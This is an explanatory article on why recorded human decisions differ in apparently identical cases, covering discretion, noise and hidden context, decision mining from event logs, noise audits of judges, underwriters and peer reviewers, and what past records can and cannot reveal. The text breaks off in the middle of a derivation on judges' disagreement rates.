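# When past human decisions differ in apparently identical cases: discretion, noise or hidden context, and what an AI agent should do

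## What does it mean that people decided differently in the same situation?

Courts, hospitals, insurers and shops keep records of what their staff decide. Sorting those records by the facts of each case usually turns up groups of cases that look the same but ended differently. An insurer may have paid one claim and refused a similar one, or a hospital may have admitted one patient and sent a similar one home. Some of these differences are harmless and others are unfair, and it is often hard to tell which from the records. This matters more now that companies hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks with many steps on its own. An agent can learn how people handle a task from these records, but where people decided differently, it has no single practice to copy.

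When people decide differently in the same situation, it is usually because the rules left the choice open, the people were inconsistent, or they knew something that nobody wrote down. Copying the majority is fairly safe if either answer was fine, but it can be badly wrong if people were acting on, say, a phone call that wasn't recorded in the file.

### Identical relative to a record

A *decision point* is a step in a task where someone must choose between actions. The *record* is what people wrote down about a case, which an analyst or an AI agent can read afterwards.

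No two cases are the same in every respect. Two requests to return a pair of shoes come on different days from different customers, one polite and one not. Calling the requests identical means that they match in every field of the record, and an extra field might have distinguished them. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) uses "observationally indistinguishable" for patients who share the same representation in an algorithm's inputs. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) write of cases that "look the same" to an algorithm but that an expert can still separate, using information missing from the training data.

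Exact matches are rare in a detailed record, so analysts usually compare cases that are similar but not identical. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* defines this formally: a group of cases counts as indistinguishable if the predictions of every model in a chosen class are at most weakly related to the outcome within the group. The choice of class matters, as does how closely cases must match. Loose matching groups cases that really differ and makes the staff look erratic, while matching on every detail, down to the minute, makes each case unique and leaves no disagreement to observe.

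Whether decisions look random also depends on which facts were recorded. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two classes of data points that overlap when the data have one feature and separate cleanly when they have two. Uncertainty that looked like chance (*aleatoric*) then turns out to have come from missing knowledge (*epistemic*). So the claim that clerks decided at random is always relative to a set of recorded facts. It may still be true. If a clerk tossed a coin, recording more facts about the customer won't explain the decision.

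Past practice at a decision point is the probability of each action A given the recorded facts X, written P(A = a | X = x), which an analyst estimates by counting past cases. Practice is *diffuse* when past decision-makers took different actions, each in a sizeable share of the cases with the same recorded facts. There is no exact threshold for "sizeable", but a split of 60 to 40 clearly qualifies, while 99 to 1 looks more like a slip or a typing error.

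The three explanations need definitions too:

- *Discretion* is room to choose among several actions that the governing rules or reasons all permit.
- *Noise* is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case.
- *Hidden context* is information that influenced the decision but is absent from the record.

Discretion, hidden context and noise are different sorts of thing, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when discussing them. Discretion depends on the rules, though legal theorists disagree about how far it extends. Hidden context depends on what the form had room to record. Whether a difference counts as noise depends partly on what the organisation wants. All three can occur at the same decision point.

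*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) has a simple way to write down hidden context: the human expert sees both X and some further information U, and the algorithm gets only X. If J stands for whoever happens to make the decision, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{u,\,j} P(a \mid x, u, j)\; P(u, j \mid x)$$

The split in the log is an average over the things the log left out and over the people who decided. Counting the logged decisions gives an estimate of that split. The explanations differ about what went into the average, and many different possibilities would produce the same split.

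### One log, three stories

In an invented example, a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and its log contains 100 late requests. All 100 have the same recorded details: the same type of product, the same price, five days late, receipt included. Staff granted 60 and refused 40. Ten clerks handled ten requests each, but the log has no column for the clerk's name. Three possible explanations for the split follow.

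*Fixed habits.* The shop's policy allows either answer. Six of the ten clerks always grant late returns and four always refuse them.

In the coin-toss case, every clerk grants at random 60% of the time, perhaps depending on mood or the length of the queue. A hundred such decisions would usually produce between about 50 and 70 grants, and this time they produced exactly 60.

Sixty of the customers had phoned to report that the courier was late. Every clerk grants those 60 requests and refuses the rest, but the log has no field for phone calls.

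Under fixed habits, the chance of a grant in the formula is 1 for six clerks and 0 for the other four. Under the coin toss, it is 0.6 for every clerk. Under the phone call, it is 1 if the customer phoned and 0 if not, whichever clerk is at the desk. The average is 0.6 in all three cases, and the shop ends up with the same log of a hundred matching rows, 60 marked granted and 40 marked refused. A cleverer algorithm couldn't tell from the log which explanation was true, because its input would be the same in each case. There are general proofs of this kind of limit.

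Telling these explanations apart requires new data. A researcher could take one of the requests, with everything that was known about it at the time (including any phone call), and give it to two clerks. The researcher could also give it to one clerk twice, far enough apart that the clerk has forgotten the first answer.

| Story | Log | Two different clerks disagree | One clerk, asked twice, disagrees |
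|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habits | 60 granted, 40 refused | about 53% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 60 granted, 40 refused | 48% | 48% |
| Phone call | 60 granted, 40 refused | 0% | 0% |

Under fixed habits, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one clerk and then a different one, and 48 of them pair a granter with a refuser, so two different clerks disagree 53% of the time. Under the coin toss, two answers differ with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, whether the second comes from a colleague or from the same clerk a month later. Under the phone call, everyone follows the same rule on the same facts, so nobody disagrees.

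A study with this design is called a *noise audit*. The figure for two different clerks is called the *inconsistency rate*, which is the probability that two decision-makers would decide a randomly chosen case differently.

The result depends heavily on what the researcher shows the clerks. Requests rebuilt from the log alone would omit the phone calls. The clerks in the phone-call shop would still show 0% disagreement, but they would refuse all 100 requests, including the 60 they had granted before. These 60 reversals would strongly suggest that the log had left something out.

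Repeated judgments can show that clerks differ and that each is steady, but finding out whether they were allowed to differ means reading the policy. If the policy had required clerks to grant these requests and four of them had misread it, the results in the table would still be 53% and 0%. In the coin-toss case, even if the policy permits either answer, so that no single decision breaks a rule, the shop probably doesn't want refunds to depend on the length of the queue. The variation is then noise within an area of discretion.

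Better record-keeping would provide some of the same information with less effort. A column for the clerk's name would expose fixed habits, since each clerk's rows would be all grants or all refusals. It would not separate the coin toss from the phone call, because most clerks in both of those shops would show a mixture. The log would also need to record the reason for each decision. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a decision record with fields for both the name and the reason, along with the version of the policy in force, the sources behind the decision and the eventual outcome. Those fields would probably reveal the phone calls. The coin toss would be harder to detect, because a clerk who decided on a whim would presumably still enter a reason.

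In practice, hidden context, steady differences between people and noise occur together. In a mixed version of the invented shop, 50 customers phoned and every clerk grants their requests. For the other 50, one clerk always grants, two decide by a fair coin and seven always refuse. The expected log is still 60 grants and 40 refusals, but two different clerks disagree about 17% of the time, and one clerk asked twice about the same request gives different answers 5% of the time. Neither rate matches any version of the shop with a single cause. Something similar seems to happen in court. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared similar bail cases in Harris County, Texas, and found that magistrates matched their own rulings 76% of the time and each other's only about 55% of the time. The gap suggests steady differences between magistrates, while the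 24% of cases in which they departed from their own rulings could be due to noise, hidden context or imperfect matching of the cases.

### Reading rules out of event logs

Researchers in *decision mining*, a field of computer science, try to recover the rules behind past decisions from records like the shop's. They start with an *event log*, a table in which each row records an activity, the case it belonged to and when it happened, often with extra data such as an amount or a status.

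*Decision Mining in Business Processes*, by Rozinat and van der Aalst, sets out the basic method. Software first maps the process from the order of events, and the forks in the map are the decision points. Each fork is then treated as a classification problem, in which past cases are the training examples, the data recorded before the fork are the inputs, and the branch taken is the answer to predict. The software trains a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the data, to predict the branch, and the analyst reads the rule off the tree. In the paper's insurance example, a claim gets a full check if the policy is "normal" and the amount is above 500. Claims of 500 or less and all claims on "premium" policies get a simpler check.

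Those two rules never overlap, so each claim has exactly one correct next step. *Decision Mining Revisited* (Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that existing methods assumed that decisions were fully deterministic and that the log contained every factor that influenced them. Applied to the late returns, such a method would produce the rule "always grant" and count 40 refusals as errors.

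Their alternative lets rules overlap. They illustrate it with traffic fines. After the police create a fine, either the driver pays (Payment), the police send a notice (Send Fine), or the case closes (Close Fine). The log includes a status, paid or unpaid.

1. Build an ordinary decision tree. It has two end points, or leaves. Paid fines go to Close Fine and unpaid fines go to Send Fine.
2. Collect the cases that each leaf gets wrong. Thirty cases fall under "unpaid", and in ten of them the next event was actually Payment. (The paper's text has "Close Fine" for this leaf at one point, but its own tree assigns unpaid fines to Send Fine.)
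3. Build a second tree from those ten cases alone. If it finds a further distinction, say between large and small fines, the method combines that condition with the original one and adds the result to the rule for the action in question. Here all ten cases are payments, so there is nothing to distinguish and the second tree has a single leaf, Payment.
4. With no further condition available, consider adding the whole condition "unpaid" to the rule for Payment. Two safeguards apply. The misclassified cases must outnumber a minimum that the user sets, and the most common action among them must exceed a set share, which was half in the paper's experiments. Ten out of ten easily passes the test on shares, and it passes the test on numbers if the minimum is below ten.

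The rules now allow an unpaid fine to lead to either Send Fine or Payment. Mannhardt and colleagues measure the gain as *fitness*, the share of events that follow the rules. Among the thirty unpaid fines, fitness rises from 20 in 30 to 30 in 30. *Precision* falls because the rules now allow two next steps instead of one.

The old assumption can produce absurd results on real data. Mannhardt and colleagues also tried both methods on a log of 1,056 hospital patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening condition usually caused by infection. At one decision point, a patient could go to normal care, go to intensive care or not be admitted. The older method produced rules that sent patients with a lactate measurement to normal care and everyone else home. Under those rules nobody would go to intensive care, although some patients in the log had. The overlapping version allowed normal care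 for anyone with a lactate measurement and, for those who also had low blood pressure, intensive care too.

The overlapping rules describe past decisions better, but they may not explain them. For the hospital, Mannhardt and colleagues think it likely that the final decision rested on factors outside the log. That is a reasonable guess about doctors at a bedside, but the log would look the same if two doctors had seen the same patient and disagreed. In the traffic-fine example, part of the difference may not come from a police decision, since a driver who pays quickly does so before the notice goes out.

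In the invented shop, the method's first tree has one leaf, "grant", and gets 40 cases wrong. All 40 are refusals, so the second tree also has one leaf, "refuse". If the minimum is below 40, the method returns one rule that granting is always possible and another that refusing is always possible. It returns the same two rules for the fixed habits, the coin toss and the phone call, because all three produce the same hundred rows.

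In their overview of the field, *Decision Discovery in Business Processes*, De Leoni and Mannhardt accept overlapping rules where information is missing or where the rules are not fully deterministic. They add that other overlaps reflect wrong decisions by the people who modelled the process and should be repaired. Telling these cases apart takes knowledge from outside the log. Rough set theory, an older line of work on inconsistent data, handles the same problem by separating certain rules from merely possible ones. For the shop, it would give no certain rule and two possible ones. *Rough set based processing of inconsistent information* argues against treating inconsistent examples as mere noise or error, since they can also reflect an imprecise description of the cases, hesitation or unstable preferences.

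(The word "noise" is a trap when reading this literature. Rozinat and van der Aalst use it for lost or wrongly logged events, and de Leoni and Mannhardt use it for the occasional wrong or unusual decision. Neither is quite the unwanted variation defined above.)

Even a rule that separates past decisions without any overlap may not be the rule that produced them. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2021), in *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results*, simulated a factory that accepts a part if its measurements fall within the tolerances on the technical drawing. A basic decision tree predicted the results with 100% accuracy but recovered none of the actual conditions. It had learned fixed cut-offs that happened to work for the parts in the data. On a real log of loan offers, all three methods they tested reached only 70 to 73% accuracy. They suggest that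 the log may have lacked the deciding factor, such as a customer's offer from another bank.

Newer systems often give a probability for each possible next step instead of a single rule. *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma, 2026) trains a separate model for each decision point and, in its experiments, treats any step with a probability of at least 0.2 as plausible. For the late returns, a well-calibrated model like this would give 0.6 for granting and 0.4 for refusing, so both would count as plausible. That is a fair description of what the clerks did, but an AI agent reading it still has to realise that the records might be missing a phone call. Current agents are weak at noticing such gaps. In *Era by Eon* (2026), a test of agents on company data, twelve agents together gave one correct answer in 72 runs on two questions where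 nothing marked which record the company relied on.

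## How much do experts disagree when they are shown the very same case?

Everyone in a noise audit reads the same file, so hidden context about the case can't explain why their answers differ. In the formula for past practice, the extra information U is the same for every decision-maker, and only the person and chance can change the answer.

A fact missing from the file, like the phone calls in the shop's log, usually shifts all the answers in the same direction. But it can cause disagreement if people guess differently about what is missing, which is a real concern when the case is only a few lines long.

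People may also know something about the case from elsewhere. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) asked federal judges to sentence the same defendants on paper, and never gave a judge the file of anyone that judge had sentenced in court. Attention and experience are harder to equalise. Two people can read the same ten pages and notice different things, and in an audit that counts as a difference between people.

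### The error equation

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, rest their case for taking noise seriously on a standard result in statistics:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

An error here is the gap between a judgment and the right answer. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter around that average. The equation follows from writing each error as the bias plus a deviation, squaring it, and averaging over all the judgments. The deviations average zero, so the cross term drops out, leaving bias squared plus noise squared.

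Reducing noise therefore reduces error even if bias stays the same. An auditor needs to know the right answer to measure bias, but not to measure noise. The right answer for any one case is a fixed number, so the judgments vary exactly as much as their errors do.

Noise has three parts. Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib, explains them with baseball umpires. Some umpires call more close pitches strikes than others do, which is *level noise*. One umpire may call close fastballs strikes and close curveballs balls, while another does the opposite, and this is *pattern noise*. *Occasion noise* is the same umpire calling the same pitch differently on two days. If pattern noise means only the differences that persist from one day to the next (*stable pattern noise*), the parts add up in squares:

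$$\text{noise}^2 = \text{level}^2 + \text{stable pattern}^2 + \text{occasion}^2$$

In an invented example, two insurance adjusters, Dana and Lee, each value two claims twice, several months apart. The figures are in thousands of dollars.

| Claim | Right answer | Dana, first | Dana, second | Lee, first | Lee, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen fire | 20 | 28 | 26 | 16 | 18 |
| Burst pipe | 40 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 40 |

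The eight valuations are 2 too high on average, so bias² is 4. Dana's average is 3 above the overall average and Lee's is 3 below, so level² is 9. Dana also values fires 2 higher and pipes 2 lower than her general level would predict, and Lee does the reverse, so stable pattern² is 4. Each valuation is 1 away from that adjuster's average for the claim, so occasion² is 1. The total is 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 18, which equals the average of the eight squared errors.

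An auditor who looked only at the burst-pipe claim would think Dana and Lee nearly agreed, because their differences in level and pattern happen to cancel out there. If each had valued each claim only once, the auditor could not have separated the stable pattern from the occasion noise. Most of the best-known audits had each person judge each case only once.

### Insurance underwriters

Underwriters decide what an insurer should charge for a risk. Kahneman and his co-authors gave underwriters at one company the same realistic cases and asked each for a figure in dollars. They measured the gap between two underwriters as a share of the average of their two figures. The company's executives expected a gap of about 10%, as with quotes of $9,500 and $10,500. The median gap was 55%, as with quotes of $7,250 and $12,750. According to the passage that Econlib quotes, 828 executives from various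 industries also gave a median answer of 10% when asked about expert judgments in general.

An audit measures variation, but by Kahneman's definition only *unwanted* variation is noise. Kahneman largely accepts this objection in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. He is concerned with organisations that want to decide "with one voice" and employ interchangeable people to do it, and he exempts film reviewers, creative work and teams whose members have different expertise. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues similarly write in *(De)Noise* (2024) that variation may in some settings carry valuable information about people's knowledge and moral views.

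The insurer fits Kahneman's description well. A customer's price depends on which underwriter happens to be free, and it is hard to see why the company would want that. It is less clear whether judges fit the description. Kahneman says that after the United States made its sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, disagreement between judges returned to roughly its old level. He says the judges were happier, but defendants may well have been less happy.

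Kling objects that the book recommends both choosing open-minded people as judges and binding them with tighter rules. He thinks tight rules could put such people off the job or stop them from using their judgment. He would also start earlier in the process. For loans, he suspects that better data about borrowers would help more than better training for underwriters.

### Judges sentencing on paper

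Partridge and Eldridge's study included all 43 active federal trial judges in the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) and seven senior judges. Over several weeks, the judges read presentence reports, the background files that probation officers write for the sentencing judge. Twenty of the reports were real, with names and other identifying details changed, and were chosen to represent the courts' ordinary work.

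In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison. The disagreement wasn't limited to a few unusual judges, since even the sixth-harshest and sixth-mildest sentences differed on prison in 12 cases. Sentences ranged from three years to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine in an extortion case, and from five to eighteen years in a bank robbery. Parole would have narrowed some of these gaps, but not the one between prison and probation. In the extortion case, the earliest possible release ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

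Partridge and Eldridge ranked the 50 judges from harshest to mildest in each of 13 cases and found only two who were consistently severe and one who was consistently lenient. The average rank of 29 judges was within three places of the middle, yet 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten mildest in at least one other. The popular explanation that some judges are harsh and others soft therefore accounts for little of the disagreement. In the terms of the error equation, level noise was small and most of the disagreement was pattern noise, occasion noise or both. The data can't separate the two because no judge sentenced the same defendant twice. Partridge and Eldridge pointed out that every judge might have had a rational and consistent explanation for all of his sentences, though the judges could not all have had the same one. Judges who were partly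 guessing could also have produced these rankings.

Judges with more than five years on the bench disagreed about as widely as newer ones. In ten further cases, half of the judges received a version with one feature changed, such as whether the defendant was addicted to heroin or had pleaded guilty. The judges disagreed about some of these features, but Partridge and Eldridge concluded that settling those disagreements would hardly have narrowed the range of sentences.

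*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) later measured the different sources of disagreement in a national survey. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges and asked them to sentence 16 invented offenders. A card for each offender gave seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), his age, criminal record and role, whether he had pleaded guilty, the money involved, and either weapon use or membership in a criminal organisation. The main analysis covered 208 judges.

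The facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, and judges' general severity or leniency (level noise) accounted for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Some interactions don't reflect disagreement. For example, a guilty plea went with shorter terms for accomplices but not for ringleaders, and every judge might think that right. But about 23 of the 34 percentage points came from judges giving the same fact different weight. Half of that concerned the type of crime, because judges disagreed about how serious robbery was compared with fraud.

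These differences seem to come more from values than from carelessness. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what each of four sentences was meant to achieve, and a majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Where the goal affected the prison term, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets usually gave the longest terms, and those who hoped to reform him gave the shortest. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentences, so some may have been rationalising. But in a separate analysis of 116 judges, about 40% of the variance in their average prison terms was associated with their region, their politics and their views on what punishment is for and how well the system achieves it.

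A judge who wants to deter crime and one who wants to reform criminals could each be consistent in sentencing the same case and still disagree with each other. Whether that disagreement counts as noise depends on whether the law leaves the choice of goal to the judge. Other stable differences come from skill. If one underwriter understands a risk better than a colleague, the gap between their figures is due to the colleague's error, and the average may be less accurate than the better underwriter's figure.

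### The paper defendant

Both studies used sentences that nobody would serve. A judge working from a file might take less care than a judge in court, who sees the defendant, hears the lawyers and knows that the sentence will change someone's life. Partridge and Eldridge called this the "paper defendant" problem. A few of the returned sentences were unlawful, which suggests that some judges may have been careless.

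Partridge and Eldridge answered the objection that the judges had not met the defendant. They argued that meeting him would change individual sentences without narrowing the range. A likeable defendant might get a lower sentence from every judge, but the disagreement would shrink only if his manner made the harsh judges more lenient and the lenient judges harsher, which seems unlikely. This is a good argument about manner but a weaker one about advocacy, because a lawyer who points out something that half of the judges had missed could well reduce their disagreement.

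They took more seriously the concern that judges might have been careless because their sentences had no consequences. If carelessness were driving the results, they reasoned, it should matter less for judges who had sentenced many similar offenders and could rely on habit. So they looked only at eight familiar kinds of offence and the 32 judges appointed before 1969, and found almost the same spread in sentences.

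Some features of the experiment probably made it understate disagreement. For example, every judge read the same report, whereas in practice different probation officers write up similar defendants differently. The experiment probably overstated disagreement in the Eastern District of New York, because it left out the judges' normal practice of consulting two colleagues before sentencing. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that their figures were a reasonably good approximation of what happened in court.

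Thin case descriptions are a bigger problem for the 1981 survey. Clancy and colleagues conceded that some of the disagreement might disappear if judges had more than seven facts, but they cited earlier research finding that people who set sentences and parole used only about five factors. Partridge and Eldridge's results support this argument, since their judges had full reports and still disagreed widely. Clancy and colleagues also found that criminal record mattered most in their survey, followed by age, role and plea, the same order as in a study of real bank robbery sentences. The judges were evidently using the facts much as they did at work, though this doesn't show how much they would have disagreed in real cases.

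### Two committees for one paper

An audit of real decisions would be a stronger reply. A court can't sentence the same person twice, but NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has on two occasions reviewed the same papers twice.

In 2014, two independent conference committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 25.9%. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) note in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a larger repeat in 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and assigned the two copies to different reviewers and chairs, who did not know about the experiment. The reviewers' and chairs' recommendations counted, so the objection about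 consequences is weak here.

The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so if both had picked at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%. The actual disagreement rate was closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Among the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

Much of the disagreement was over borderline papers. Chairs had marked which of their decisions could easily have gone the other way, and counting those as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite conclusions even though each was unanimous.

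Afterwards, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. They received responses about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, chairs said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other one had been right. From the written comments, Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that in some cases the committees disagreed about the value of the work, and in others one committee had found a serious problem the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper.

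People can have the same file and still decide on different facts. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) broke the 2021 reviews into separate points. Only 34.3% of reviewers' points also came up in the other committee's reviews, and 81% of the distinct issues were each raised by only one reviewer. Some of the points were wrong. An AI model judged that the reviewed papers clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete criticisms, though this figure may be a little high because the model checked the final versions, in which authors could already have dealt with valid complaints.

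The two committees didn't always see quite the same case. Authors knew about both copies of their paper, and some put more effort into answering the reviewers who seemed friendlier. For 50 papers, they replied only on the copy with the higher score. Just two of those papers were eventually accepted, so these one-sided replies can explain few of the 203 splits. Subtler differences in effort may explain some more.

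Newer estimates look similar. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from ICLR, another machine learning conference, to simulate a second committee for papers from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. These estimates are probably too low. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement among papers that had reached a decision, but the actual figure was 26.6%.

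Individual reviewers agree even less than committees do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) has data on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, an independent reviewer ranked the pair the same way 61% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The error equation is awkward to apply to peer review, because nobody knows the right score for a paper. Liu and colleagues use the average score that all eligible reviewers would give as the target, so a committee's error is entirely noise. To reduce it, they propose a checklist of common criticisms, which an AI model checks against the paper for all reviewers. This should make their scores more alike, but it could also add bias by drawing everyone's attention away from something important. By the error equation, any remedy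 helps only if it reduces variance by more than the squared bias it adds. In simulations with AI reviewers, the checklist cut the mean squared error of a three-reviewer committee by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. In a small study with 20 people, it lowered the error in their ranking of papers from 0.48 to 0.22.

Measuring each reviewer's error against the average is questionable, though. If one reviewer in twenty notices that a proof is broken, the average of all twenty will still be favourable, and the reviewer who got it right will have the largest measured error.

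### Asking the same person twice

Kahneman told Nesterak that he was mainly interested in noise in the form of variation between individuals. It is also the easiest kind of variation to dispute as noise, since the individuals may differ in values or skill. Those explanations mostly don't apply when one person gives two different answers to the same file. Unless the person learned something in between or sees the two options as equally good, the difference is plainly noise.

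There is much less evidence of this kind. Clancy and colleagues say they didn't measure it, and Partridge and Eldridge left it out of their definition of disparity. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists assessed the same biopsy samples at two different times, and the two sets of assessments correlated at only 0.61. On the usual assumption that each reading is a stable opinion plus an unrelated random error, about 39% of the variance in a single reading is occasion noise. The correlation doesn't show how often a patient's diagnosis would have changed. Software experts' estimates of how long the same task would take differed by 71%.

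Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues (2020), in *Man vs machine*, tested geoscientists who steer oil wells. At a workshop in Norway, the participants drilled simulated wells in an app, making up to 14 decisions in each round as new measurements came in. They didn't know that the third round was an exact copy of the second. Of the 29 people in the final analysis, only two steered even partly the same course both times.

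Using an unfamiliar app for six minutes differs from normal drilling work, and a participant who did badly in round two may have deliberately tried something different. The task also magnifies small differences, because each turn of the drill affects what it measures next. Even so, Alyaev and colleagues found few signs of learning between the two rounds, and only two of the top 11 entries improved. Their software, which always makes the same decisions given the same inputs, scored better overall than 28 of the 29 people. But consistency did not guarantee good decisions, since the two partly consistent experts scored much lower than the software.

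## What can past records alone reveal about why decisions differed?

Noise audits take time and willing participants, so most organisations have only their ordinary records, in which one person decided each case once. A hidden fact can explain any pattern of decisions in such records. The phone-call story fits the log of late returns perfectly, but a similar story would fit if the clerks had granted 10 requests or 95. If there were more than two possible actions, the hidden fact would need more possible values. The phone-call story may well be true, but its fit with the log is no evidence for it, because a story of this kind can be made to fit any log.

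### What private information could explain

An analyst who knows what the clerks want can rule out some of these explanations. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this when the analyst sees only how often people take each action. In one example, the analyst knows how often a bail judge releases defendants, but not how often the judge releases those who would go on to reoffend. Whether some private information about the defendants could have made that release rate a sensible response depends on how common reoffending is and how bad the judge thinks each kind of mistake would be.

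Suppose the clerks in the invented shop want to grant a late return if the customer has a good excuse and refuse it otherwise, and they think both mistakes are equally bad. A clerk should then grant the request if a good excuse is at least 50% likely. If the clerks judge these chances correctly, at least half of the 60 customers who got a refund had a good excuse, so the total is at least 30. At most half of the 40 who were refused had one, so the total is at most 60 + 20 = 80. Private information can therefore explain the log only if between 30% and 80% of late customers had a good excuse.

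If the courier's records showed that only 10% of them did, no phone call or hunch could justify 60 refunds. The clerks would have to be making mistakes or pursuing another goal, such as avoiding arguments with customers.

But the log doesn't contain the courier's records or the clerks' aims. Doval and colleagues point out that an analyst who is free to assume anything about both can always explain the choices by assuming the clerks were indifferent between granting and refusing.

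The test also can't separate hidden context from noise. Doval and colleagues suggest applying it to people who perceive the right action only unclearly, because an unclear perception works mathematically like private information. A clerk who misread parts of a clear file could produce the same decision frequencies as one who heard extra information over a bad phone line.

### Goals and mistakes

We cannot learn the clerks' aims from their decisions without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which is a set of methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

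In their model, a person has a *reward function*, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function can be made to fit it, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour whatever the person wants.

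For a clerk who refuses every late return, at least three explanations fit:

- The clerk wants to refuse and does so competently.
- The clerk doesn't care either way and refuses out of habit.
- The clerk wants to grant the requests and always picks the action that serves this aim worst.

Watching the clerk for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

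The third explanation seems silly, but the usual remedy of preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. By that measure, all three explanations above are among the simplest, because a few extra instructions are enough to build them from a description of the behaviour. A realistic account, with ordinary human goals and a list of particular biases, is longer, so a preference for simplicity favours the wrong accounts over it. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish the realistic account from one of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans in reverse.

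This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable language, but there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

A manager can still make sense of the clerk's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must share assumptions about what others want. A manager might assume, for example, that clerks broadly want to follow the returns policy. An AI system that learns from records also needs such *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, but it can't get them from the records alone.

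### Dealing out cases at random

Records are much more informative if they name the decision-maker and if the organisation assigned the cases at random. Many courts assign cases this way, so each judge's cases have roughly the same mix of facts, including those nobody wrote down.

The match gets closer as each clerk handles more requests. If 60% of the shop's late customers phoned, a clerk with ten random requests could easily get four callers or eight, while a clerk with 200 would almost certainly get between 100 and 140. So if one clerk granted 90% of 200 such requests and another granted 30% of 200, the phone calls can't be the reason for the gap, and the clerks must differ in how they decide.

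Hidden context may still explain each individual decision. The stricter clerk might grant exactly those requests where the customer phoned twice, and nobody could tell from the log. A judge may also learn more than a colleague by asking more questions. The unrecorded information then contributes to the gap between their decisions, but only because they question people differently.

Similar rates are much harder to interpret than different ones. Even with random assignment, the records can't distinguish the coin toss from the phone call, because every clerk in both shops grants about 60% of requests.

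Case assignment also has to be properly random. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) lists several ways in which comparisons between US immigration judges can go wrong even though the courts assign cases at random. Some judges may get more cases involving children. Two judges who served in different years could never have received the same case. Some people decide whether to apply for asylum after learning who their judge is. And in 28.7% of the cases studied, the judge at the last hearing was not the judge at the first.

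To avoid these problems, they attribute each case to the judge who first received it, and compare that judge only with colleagues who were scheduled in the same court on the same day. They also leave out whether the applicant had a lawyer, although it predicts success, because some applicants hired one after learning who the judge was.

### How often would two judges disagree?

A gap between two judges' grant rates shows that they would decide some cases differently, but not how many. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might grant the same half, grant opposite halves, or decide at random. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) shows how to calculate the range of possible disagreement. The worked figures below come from a conference draft of the article.

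Suppose that two judges would grant shares $p$ and $q$ of the same set of cases, and that both would grant a share $t$. The first judge alone would grant $p - t$ and the second alone $q - t$, so they disagree on

$$d = p + q - 2t$$

The records give $p$ and $q$ but not $t$, because only one judge decided each case. The overlap $t$ can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates. Nor can it be smaller than zero or, if the rates add up to more than 100%, than the excess over 100%. Putting these limits into the equation gives

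$$|p - q| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q)$$

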